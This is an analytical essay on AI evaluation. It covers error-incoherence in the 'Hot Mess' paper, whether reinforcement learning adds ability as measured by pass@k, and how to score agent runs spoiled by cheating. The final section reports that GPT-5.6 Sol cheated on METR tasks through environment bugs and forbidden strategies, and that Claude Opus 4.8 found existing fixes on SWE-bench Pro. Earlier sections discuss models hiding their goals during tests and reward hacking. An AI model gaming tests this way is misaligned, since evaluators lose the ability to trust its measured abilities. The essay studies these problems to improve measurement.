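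On the multiple-choice safety questions, Hägele and colleagues show only the question sets with noticeable trends, so their claim of a rise across all tasks is less well supported here than for GPQA. When they removed the answer options, there was no single right answer to measure bias against, so they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how widely the answers spread. The spread grew with length, with a few exceptions. But this measure doesn't show what share of the error comes from variance, and two acceptable answers with different content would also increase the spread.

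Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run when asked about being disconnected. This is the paper's most vivid example, but it was chosen because it had one of the highest variances in the data, so it does not show typical behaviour.

### Length or difficulty

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so sorting runs by length also sorts them by difficulty. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and, to address it, also compare runs on the same question. They split a model's runs on each GPQA question at the median length, and split SWE-bench runs the same way by number of actions. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer halves, while average accuracy was similar.

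This rules out different questions as the explanation for the whole rise, but it does not show that longer reasoning makes a model erratic. Average accuracy can be similar even when accuracy on individual questions changes in opposite directions, as in this invented example with two questions.

| | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Always right | Right half the time |
| Question 2 | Always the same wrong answer | Right half the time, otherwise that same wrong answer |
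| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.50 |

In the longer runs, the model sometimes fails a question it would otherwise have got right and sometimes solves one it would otherwise have failed. Both changes count as incoherence in the ratio, although the second is an improvement.

The question itself may also make long answers more varied. There may be a short argument for only one of the options but longer arguments for several, in which case any solver's long answers would vary more. A run may also become long because the model has met a difficulty and is going back and forth between options. On SWE-bench, the runs that hit the message limit are also in the longer half by definition.

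An experimenter can test whether longer reasoning makes errors more scattered by changing its length on purpose. Hägele and colleagues did something close to this when they raised the reasoning budget, the developer's setting for how much a model may think. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget lets a model backtrack and correct itself more often. When reasoning length varied naturally, longer reasoning went with more incoherence, and this effect was much larger. In the budget experiment, their only comparison that controlled how much commercial models reasoned, extra reasoning did not by itself make errors more scattered.

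*Latent Coherence* (2026) found no link either, though for a different kind of coherence. It tested whether models' probability judgments agree with one another, as the law of total probability requires. When a model reasoned for longer under one wording of a question than under another, its judgments were neither more nor less coherent. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was clearly different from zero.

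The within-question comparison therefore addresses part of the objection. A long run suggests that the model might answer differently next time, so an evaluator can use run length to help decide which questions to repeat. The data do not show that shortening the run would help.

### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues wrote in their abstract that in several settings "larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". To test the effect of model size, they grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the questions with the shortest reasoning. On those with the longest, it stayed level or rose, a trend they call noisy. In the other two families they tested, error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions tended to rise with size for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

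*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical blog post, objects that this emphasis is selective. For Gemma, error-incoherence fell with model size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest, and the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise. The critic was largely right on this point. The conference website's summary of *The Hot Mess of AI* now describes the effect of size as "task and experiment dependent", and Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent in their revised blog post.

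Ordinary learning would produce much the same pattern. Suppose as models grow, they first fail a question on every run, then solve it half the time, and finally solve it every time. The table shows this for ten hard and ten easy questions, where all the wrong answers to a given question are the same option.

| Questions and model | Never solved | Solved half the time | Always solved | Accuracy | Error-incoherence |
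|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, smaller model | 4 | 6 | 0 | 30% | 0.21 |
| Hard, larger model | 2 | 8 | 0 | 40% | 0.33 |
| Easy, smaller model | 1 | 3 | 6 | 75% | 0.30 |
| Easy, larger model | 1 | 1 | 8 | 85% | 0.17 |

On the hard questions, the ratio rises because the larger model sometimes solves questions that the smaller one never could. On the easy ones, it falls because the larger model consistently solves the questions that had mixed results, while the one persistent failure remains. Neither change requires the larger model to be more or less erratic in general, and the rise on hard questions may reflect greater capability.

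For Gemma and Llama, the way the evaluators scored unreadable answers could add to the effect. When the program could not find an answer in the output, they recorded equal probabilities for all four options. A model that never produced a readable answer would therefore have the same record on every run and an error-incoherence of 0. If larger models follow the format more often, their error-incoherence could rise for that reason alone. This did not happen with Qwen3, whose answers the program could read.

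Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger models got closer to that point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. They conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. But the models ran at temperature zero from 4,096 starting points, so variance here measures differences between starting points, whereas in the other experiments it measures differences between repeated runs of one task. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* adds that the smallest models' bias came from a lack of ability, since they strayed from the optimiser's path and stopped making progress. Nothing suggests that they were following a different objective.

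### Averaging several runs

If errors scatter, combining several runs should reduce them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. With E answers in a group, the variance fell to about 1/E of its original value and the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. (In the Kullback-Leibler version the bias fell slightly too, because of the small number added to each probability.)

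For the question with 60% accuracy and all errors on one option, averaging four runs would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.27. Averaging 32 runs would cut the variance to 0.015 and error-incoherence to about 0.04. The total error would fall from 0.80 to 0.335, but more runs could not bring it below the bias of 0.32. A model can therefore become almost perfectly coherent by this measure and still assign 40% of its probability to a wrong option.

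A majority vote over 31 such runs would instead choose the right option about 87% of the time, because it keeps only the most common answer. On a question where the model is right 40% of the time and all its errors fall on one option, the same vote would be right only about 13% of the time. Whether repetition removes an error therefore depends on which answer is most common, and error-incoherence does not measure that.

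Averaging is also of limited use to agents. Someone can ask a science question 32 times and average the answers, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually cannot undo the action and try again. Hägele and colleagues point this out. They expect other forms of error correction to have an effect similar to that of averaging, though they did not test any on agents.

### The word "incoherence"

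*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* accuses the researchers of moving between their technical definition of "incoherence" and the everyday meaning. Under the technical definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely incoherent, because nearly all of its error comes from variance, even though it is hardly ever wrong, while a broken program that always prints the same answer would be perfectly coherent.

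The paper's use of an earlier survey supports the accusation. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described as how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. Hägele and colleagues present this result next to their measurements as if both concerned the same quantity, although a large company, for example, may pursue many goals at once and still answer a science question the same way every time.

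One of the researchers replied under the critical post, agreed that the word had caused confusion, and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher added that the work had not measured how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within one run are related. In the revised paper, Hägele and colleagues mostly write "error-incoherence", and they explain in their revised blog post that they care about what the errors look like, not how often they occur.

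The narrower term resolves most of this objection because the quantity is well defined and readers can now see what it is. But the title and the phrase "hot mess" remain, and they still lead readers toward the broader interpretation.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, makes the related complaint that the method measures whether answers agree with each other, not whether they agree with reality. This is only partly right, because the bias term compares the average answer with the answer key, so a model that is consistently wrong gets a high bias. But the complaint does apply wherever nobody has a correct and current key. Kinne describes a model whose outputs gradually move away from the facts while it still passes every standard check. The method would count this as a consistent error if the key were current, but an evaluator with an outdated key would record no error.

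### Several causes in one number

Error-incoherence combines failures that need different remedies. On GPQA, a model may change its answer because of a random draw or because it saw different worked examples. The evaluators separately counted how often each cause changed an answer. They had three runs for each of ten sets of examples, so they could also have split the variance into a part between sets and a part within sets. Steadier sampling might reduce the variance within sets, but reducing the variance between sets calls for a model less sensitive to its prompt.

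On long tasks, an agent may also fail because it lost track of a requirement it read thousands of words earlier, or because it never looked for information that was one tool call away. Firestone's procedure of removing the suspected obstacle could separate these two causes. An experimenter would repeat the requirement just before the decision in one set of runs, and prompt the agent to look for missing information in another. If the first change fixed the failure, the agent had probably lost track of the requirement.

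Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate mechanisms. They made one small attempt, counting how often the word "Wait" appeared in the reasoning of Qwen3 models as a rough sign of self-correction. On GPQA they found no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, more frequent use was associated with more scattered errors, which might mean that the models second-guessed their answers too much. The objection about pooled causes therefore still applies, and although it doesn't undermine the measured trend, it limits what a developer can do with it.

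What evaluators vary between runs also determines what counts as bias. Simhi and colleagues used a distracting story to provoke confident errors. Many of these errors could have counted as bias if every run had contained the same story, but some would have counted as variance if the story had differed between runs.

### Predictions about misaligned AI

Hägele and colleagues treat bias as a sign of misalignment, in which a system consistently pursues a goal other than the one its creators intended, and variance as a sign of accidents. Because variance makes up a growing share of the error on longer tasks, they expect advanced systems on complex tasks to fail mostly by accident. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

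The inference from bias to goals is the weak step in the argument. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times has high bias, but the cause is probably a gap in its knowledge. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* describes this as the difference between lacking an ability and tending to do something else. Most of the tests measured ability, so neither bias nor variance in the answers is much evidence of what the models were trying to achieve. The safety questions come closer to testing this, but they record only what models say they would do.

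A model whose results vary widely between runs can also pursue a mistaken idea persistently within one run. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that its business had closed and kept to that belief, while in another it made a large profit. An evaluator who compared only the final results would class this as scattered failure and miss the persistence within the bad run. If the agent had controlled something more important than a vending machine, that persistence could have done serious harm, however well the other runs went. The researcher's reply listed this kind of consistency within a run as unmeasured.

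Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Language models are dynamical systems, moving from state to state as they produce text. Only a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems steadily optimise one fixed goal. The critical post answers, with text from Claude Opus 4.5, that the share of systems able to write grammatical English is just as small. Developers get such systems by training for them, and they are now training models to complete long and difficult tasks. This answer is sound and greatly weakens the theoretical argument.

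Another objection is that a system might hide its goals by behaving well whenever it is tested. Evaluators would then find few consistent errors, and the remaining mistakes could be unintended. The system's error-incoherence would be high, but this would look reassuring only because the system had hidden its goals. No measure that relies on errors visible in a test can deal with this case.

The researchers divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tests but expect it to dominate where developers choose the objective badly, so they recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a system earns its training reward in a way its developers did not intend. The recommendation is reasonable, but their data give it little support, because the tests contained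 hardly any error of that kind.

After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised the blog post. They had called the results evidence that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and now call them "a piece of evidence". They still predict industrial accidents in the paper's abstract. They also replaced the claim that the findings shift the priorities of alignment research with the claim that people should worry relatively more about reward hacking. They list as a limitation that bias and variance need a well-defined target, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, which Kinne later used against their conclusions.

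Kinne accepts the rise in variance but rejects the advice that critics expect regulators to draw from it, which is to prepare more for accidents than for wrong goals. That judgment fits the evidence. Testing the prediction would require open-ended tasks in which a system could pursue a goal of its own, many runs of each task, and a record of the outcome each failed run was heading towards. If the failed runs were heading towards the same unwanted outcome, possible explanations would include a shared goal and a shared misunderstanding of the task.

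## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or steadiness

When further training raises a model's average score, the model may now be able to solve new problems, or it may solve the same problems more often. Researchers disagree about which of these happens in reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a main method for producing reasoning models. In this method, the model attempts each training problem several times, and a program checks every final answer. Training then makes the attempts that passed more likely and those that failed less likely.

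Since 2025, researchers have used pass@k to separate the two effects. If training only makes a model steadier, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large k stays about the same, because a model that occasionally solved a problem before training would already succeed at least once in a few hundred runs. If training adds ability, pass@k should rise at large k too.

### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The six mathematics tests ranged from grade-school problems to AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a hard American school competition. They also used three programming tests and two tests with images. The largest k, the number of answers sampled per problem,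 was usually 128 or 1,024.

The trained models led at small k. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models (the versions before training) caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained version solved.

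The next table follows the 7-billion-parameter model through training on olympiad-level problems. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

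Yue and colleagues inferred that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more frequent, and that the model loses some rarer ones. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

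The evidence that training adds little at large k is stronger than the evidence that it takes ability away. When the team compared six training algorithms, three scored 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model at k = 256 on the new problems, and all six scored slightly above it on MATH500. These differences are only a handful of problems. The drop after 450 steps is larger, about 43 of the 821 new problems.

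Some of the gain at k = 1 probably comes from formatting. The base models received no worked examples and often produced unformatted or nonsensical responses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a scorer that accepted a right answer in any marked box in the response, and the base model's scores improved on every test. The paper therefore attributes part of the early gain from training to better instruction following. That improvement is still useful to a developer, but it is not evidence that the model has become better at mathematics.

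### Lucky answers at large k

A base model's lead at large k can also come from luck. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem but hits the right answer by chance on 2% of its runs. Then

pass@100 = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.867

so pass@100 makes a complete inability look like a solved problem 87% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who picked one at random would have a pass@1,024 of about 64%.

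Lucky guesses alone can make the curves cross. Suppose a base model can solve five of ten problems, but gets each of them right on only half of its runs. It guesses on the other five, with a 2% chance of being right each time. After training, it solves the first five on every run, and for each of the others it repeats the same wrong answer every time.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
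| Base model | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Trained model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Base model without lucky answers | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model is steadier than the base model and no less able, yet by 100 attempts per problem (k = 100), the base model seems to solve almost twice as many problems.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved on fewer than 5% of its runs. On the grade-school test, the base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with correct reasoning at least once. For AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The base model had solved seven of the hardest remaining problems. One was ambiguous, and the model had used correct reasoning at least once on five of the other six.

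These samples are small, but luck is unlikely to fully explain the result, because the curves also crossed on the programming tests, where luck helps much less.

### Requiring correct reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called CoT-Pass@K. It is the same as pass@k, except that a run succeeds only if both its final answer and its written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct.

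Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. There were too many solutions for people to read, so they used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning in each one several times. They reported results under three rules, which accepted the reasoning if any, most or all of the verdicts were positive. They also checked some of the verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

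The base model caught up with the trained one under ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But under the stricter rule, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. The gap was much smaller on two easier tests, MATH500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

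If the judge makes occasional mistakes, lucky answers can still count as successes at large K. Suppose 2% of runs hit the answer by chance and the judge accepts a tenth of these as sound. Then 0.2% of runs are false successes, and the chance of at least one in a thousand runs is about 86%, almost the same as for a hundred runs without a judge. False rejections could lower the base model's score more than the trained model's, because the judge had to reject incomplete reasoning and a base model may skip steps on problems it can solve. Requiring all verdicts to be positive makes false successes rarer but false rejections more common.

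Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer could improve the reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning 20% of the time, and half of the attempts are sound. The average attempt then succeeds 55% of the time. Because sound attempts do better than this average, training makes them more frequent. But flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer still earns the full reward. When the team repeated the training, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial share of its right answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

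### Requiring more than one success

Counting successes is cheaper than judging reasoning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a set fraction τ of k runs succeed. If c of n runs at a problem were right, the estimate is

G-Pass@k = Σ C(c, j) × C(n−c, k−j) / C(n, k)

where the sum runs from j = τk, rounded up, to k. When τ is close to zero, a single success is enough and the measure equals pass@k. When τ is 1, every run must succeed and it equals pass^k. For the two imaginary models that both scored 60% over ten runs per question, the values at k = 3 are as follows.

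| Successes required | Model A (same result every run) | Model B (six right runs on every question) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three (pass@3) | 0.60 | 0.967 |
| At least two of three | 0.60 | 0.667 |
| All three (pass^3) | 0.60 | 0.167 |

Liu and colleagues ran each model 48 times on mathematics problems from recent competitions and exams. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.6% when half of 16 runs had to succeed and 69.5% when all 16 did. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, fell from 74.9% to 40.1%. The threshold can also change a ranking, as Qwen2.5-Math-72B beat Mistral Large 52.7% to 39.4% when half the runs had to succeed but scored lower, 27.9% to 32.9%, when all of them did. All four models are now old.

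An evaluator could apply the measure to this dispute by plotting it against τ before and after training. Added steadiness would raise scores at high thresholds but barely change them at thresholds near zero, whereas added ability would raise both. A high threshold excludes nearly all lucky successes. A model with a 2% chance of getting the right answer by luck on each run has less than one chance in a billion of doing so on eight or more of 16 runs. But a high threshold also excludes real solutions that the model finds only rarely, which are the ones in dispute.

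### Problems the base model never solved

The training method itself suggests why new abilities might be rare. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, each attempt's reward is compared with the average for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt at a problem fails, all rewards equal the average and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from the problem. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, a group of eight attempts will contain a success less than 1% of the time, and a group of 512 about 40% of the time.

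More attempts per problem can help where more training steps do not. *BroRL* (2025) increased the attempts per problem from 16 to 512 for a model whose progress had stalled after 3,000 training steps. It reports that the model started improving again, while continuing with 16 attempts led to stagnation and then decline. The comparison used overall scores in mathematics, code and puzzles, so the improvement could be in either ability or steadiness.

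Chen and colleagues tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began to solve some of them early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had solved before. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model solves new problems. Sampling noise would produce some new successes even without training, because a problem with a success rate of 0.2% fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

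In a further experiment, they trained only on problems the model had got wrong on all eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the harder tests. It worked because their algorithm, unlike GRPO, penalises wrong attempts even when there is no right one to compare them with, so the model learns to avoid its usual mistakes and tries other answers more often. A refined version of the method matched the base model to within 0.4 points at k = 256 on three tests and beat it by 10 points on AIME 2025 (three of 30 problems). The scorer did not check the reasoning, and a model that gives more varied answers will also be right by luck more often.

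Reinforcement learning had a larger effect when combined with outside help. Cai and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three mathematics tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. When the team added a teacher's solutions to about 20 carefully chosen problems in each of three rounds, pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. This gain came from the combination of reinforcement learning and the teacher's solutions, which supplied reasoning that the models had not produced themselves.

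The clearest reports of new ability without a teacher come from artificial tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of programming problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts the researchers gave it. During training, the reward stayed close to zero for a long time, and then accuracy rose abruptly to nearly perfect. But *OMEGA* (2025) tested mathematics problems that require a new strategy and found that accuracy was near zero in most settings even after training.

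Results are also mixed on whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills they already have. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the model had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. If earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills.

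### The strongest results of 2026

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a mathematical argument for the view that training only redistributes ability. It treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem. Training multiplies the weight of a strategy by a factor that grows with its average success f:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(τf)

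where τ here stands for the amount of training. The weights must add up to 1, so strengthening one strategy weakens another.

Suppose strategy A always solves eight of ten problems, and strategy B always solves the other two. A base model that uses A on 60% of its runs and B on 40% has a pass@1 of 0.56 and a pass@100 of almost exactly 1. If training shifts those shares to 99% and 1%, pass@1 rises to 0.79 and pass@100 falls to 0.93. Liu proves that when every strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any gain in pass@1 makes the model worse at at least one problem. The pass@k curves of the base and trained models must cross if the problems that were hardest for the base model can be solved only by strategies with below-average success.

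The theorem explains how a crossing can arise, but it cannot show that training never creates a strategy, because the model assumes a fixed list of strategies. The model also allows gains without losses, for example when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

Measurements suggesting that reinforcement learning adds steadiness rather than ability show smaller effects. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise argues that without outside exploration, training mainly reweights what the base model already produces.

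The best evidence for added ability comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what a program should do. The trained model was ahead at every k. At k = 256 it solved 96.3% of the problems, against 85.7% for the starting model, and its pass@8 was higher than the starting model's pass@256. Within 256 runs, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. A whole specification is also harder to guess than a number below 1,000.

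This result contradicts the claim that the curves always cross within a few hundred runs. It does not show that the starting model could never solve the 33 problems. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, though partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

*KARL* (2026) also found improvement at every k it compared, for agents that search for information. The trained agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in 16. This is a large gain in efficiency, but Yue and colleagues often observed crossings at larger k, so 16 attempts are too few to rule one out.

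Part of the conflict may come from differences between the tasks. *AuXSpec* cites earlier work in which prolonged training added most where the starting model was weak. Base models were probably trained on a lot of school mathematics, and may already be able to solve most of the problems in the usual tests, if only rarely. Formal specifications are more specialised, so training has more to add.

### One success in a thousand runs

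The remaining disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand runs on average has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1,000 of 63%. Yue and colleagues count a model as able to solve a problem if any of k runs succeeds. They concede that even random text would contain the solution if k were astronomically large, but defend values such as 128 and 1,024 as computationally feasible. Wen and colleagues also require sound reasoning, which excludes guesses but sets no minimum for how often the model must produce a sound solution.

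*The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives a practical reason to count rare successes. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a correct solution that the model sometimes produces, so a high pass@k indicates what the model could learn. A developer who can train the model, or an evaluator worried that someone else might, should therefore take a success rate of one in a thousand seriously. Such a rare solution is still of little use to someone who needs a single answer, as are facts that models hold but almost never state.

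On long problems, a gain in steadiness can also be a gain in ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes single steps more reliable and so lets a model complete long chains of reasoning that previously failed. Under the constant-error baseline, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% lifts the success rate over 100 steps from 0.003% to 37%. An evaluator who looks at single steps would see a model that has become steadier at what it could already do, but one who runs each full problem a thousand times would probably see a new ability.

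The number of attempts during training makes it even harder to separate new ability from added steadiness. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, 450 steps with 128 problems each and eight attempts per problem came to 460,800 attempts. Suppose a method for solving one family of problems appears once in 100,000 attempts. A test with 1,024 runs would miss it about 99% of the time, but the same amount of training on that family would produce it four or five times and could reinforce it. This might explain some of the abrupt gains in *RL Grokking Recipe*. One side would call the result a new ability because it had not appeared in any practical test, and the other would call it an old one because the model had to produce it before training could reinforce it.

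## Runs spoiled by rule-breaking or faulty test machinery

An agent can pass a test by breaking its rules or fail because the computer running the test crashed. Neither result shows whether the agent could have done the task, and neither is behavioural instability, but the evaluator still has to score the run. In June 2026, the choice of how to score such runs changed METR's estimate of one model's ability more than twentyfold.

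### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR again measures ability by the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR (2026) notes that the horizon is not how long an AI system can work independently.

OpenAI gave METR access to its model GPT-5.6 Sol before releasing it. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result than the model would by solving the task within the expected constraints. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

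| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

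The model's ranking also depends on how evaluators count its cheating runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the standard rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, while counting the cheating runs as successes would put it far ahead of both. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, seems to have raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Citing results shared by an observer, gentic.news reported that its time horizon was about 5.7 hours under the standard rule and much longer if cheating runs counted as successes.

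### What each treatment assumes

Suppose a model makes 100 runs. It follows the rules in 70, succeeding in 40 and failing in 30, and breaks them in the other 30. To estimate its ability, an evaluator needs to know how many of the rule-breaking runs would have succeeded if the model had followed the rules. Each way of scoring those runs assumes a different number.

| Treatment of the 30 runs | Calculation | Score | Implied honest successes among the 30 |
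|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40/100 | 40% | 0 |
| Discard | 40/70 | 57% | about 17 |
| Count as successes | 70/100 | 70% | 30 |

If the evaluator has classified every run correctly, the model's success rate without rule-breaking must lie between 40% and 70%. The range is as wide as the share of runs in which the model broke the rules, so two such runs would have given a range of two percentage points. Any rule-breaking that the evaluator missed among the successes reduces the lower limit, which falls to 34% if the model also broke the rules in six of the 40 apparently honest successes.

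A run in which a model breaks the rules does not by itself show whether the model could have solved the task within them. The model may look for a loophole because it is stuck, in which case the run would probably have failed without one. But it may also find a loophole early and use it before trying anything else, even if it could have solved the task properly.

The coding-tool company Cursor found evidence of the second kind on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. OpenAI had recommended this test after finding that faulty design and contamination had made the older SWE-bench Verified uninformative. Cursor had an AI agent audit the runs and concluded that in well over half of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 had found an existing fix instead of working one out. Counting all of those as failures would have cut the score by more than half. When Cursor blocked the sources of these fixes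 and reran the test, the score fell by less than a fifth, so the model could apparently solve many of those problems without finding an existing fix.

Cursor's own model lost a larger share of its score. The comparison is imperfect because Cursor restricted internet access in the second test, which could also have made honest work harder, and the auditing agent may have misjudged some runs. But rerunning the task with the loophole closed provides evidence that no method of rescoring the original runs can.

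METR removed 15 of its tasks and revised others, mostly because they had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or weaknesses that a model could easily exploit (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol still found ways to cheat on the revised set.

### Why the instructions matter

METR believes that its harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect the cheating rate, as well as the model's own tendencies. OpenAI's account of the model makes this plausible. Transformer reports that OpenAI, in the system card, attributes much of the unwanted behaviour to the model being eager to finish the task and reading the user's instructions too permissively. A model that assumes anything not forbidden is allowed should break fewer rules when the instructions state them.

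Suppose that clearer instructions reduce the 30 rule-breaking runs to 10, and that the other 20 become 12 honest successes and eight honest failures. The model's score rises from 40% to 52% if rule-breaking counts as failure, but falls from 70% to 62% if it counts as success, even though its ability has not changed. Discarding the rule-breaking runs gives 58%, almost the same as before, but only because the 20 runs happened to succeed at about the same rate as the rest.

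If a task's instructions don't rule out a method, a reviewer may also call a run cheating when the model simply understood the task differently. This is partly a fault in the test, like the ambiguous instructions that Yao and colleagues looked for when they built τ-bench.

### Discarded runs as missing data

Discarding the doubtful runs turns them into missing data. The remaining runs give a fair estimate only if the discarded ones would have had similar results, which is unlikely if a model breaks rules more often on hard tasks.

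| Tasks | Honest successes | Honest failures | Rule-breaking runs | Success rate after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 36 | 9 | 5 | 80% |
| Long | 4 | 21 | 25 | 16% |
| All | 40 | 30 | 30 | 57% |

Long tasks made up half of the original runs but only 25 of the remaining 70. The overall 57% is therefore too high even if the discarded runs on each kind of task resemble the ones that remain. Restoring equal weight to short and long tasks lowers it to 48%. If the model broke the rules mainly on runs where it was stuck, 48% is still too high.

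Reweighting can't help with a task if every run on it involved cheating. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, discarding such runs left several informative long tasks with no data. METR had few long tasks to begin with. Of the 228 tasks in its set, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more.

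Long tasks show where a model starts to fail. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't to bracket the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, and the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol had even fewer results from long tasks, so the data could hardly rule out a very long horizon, and its upper limit reached 11,400 hours.

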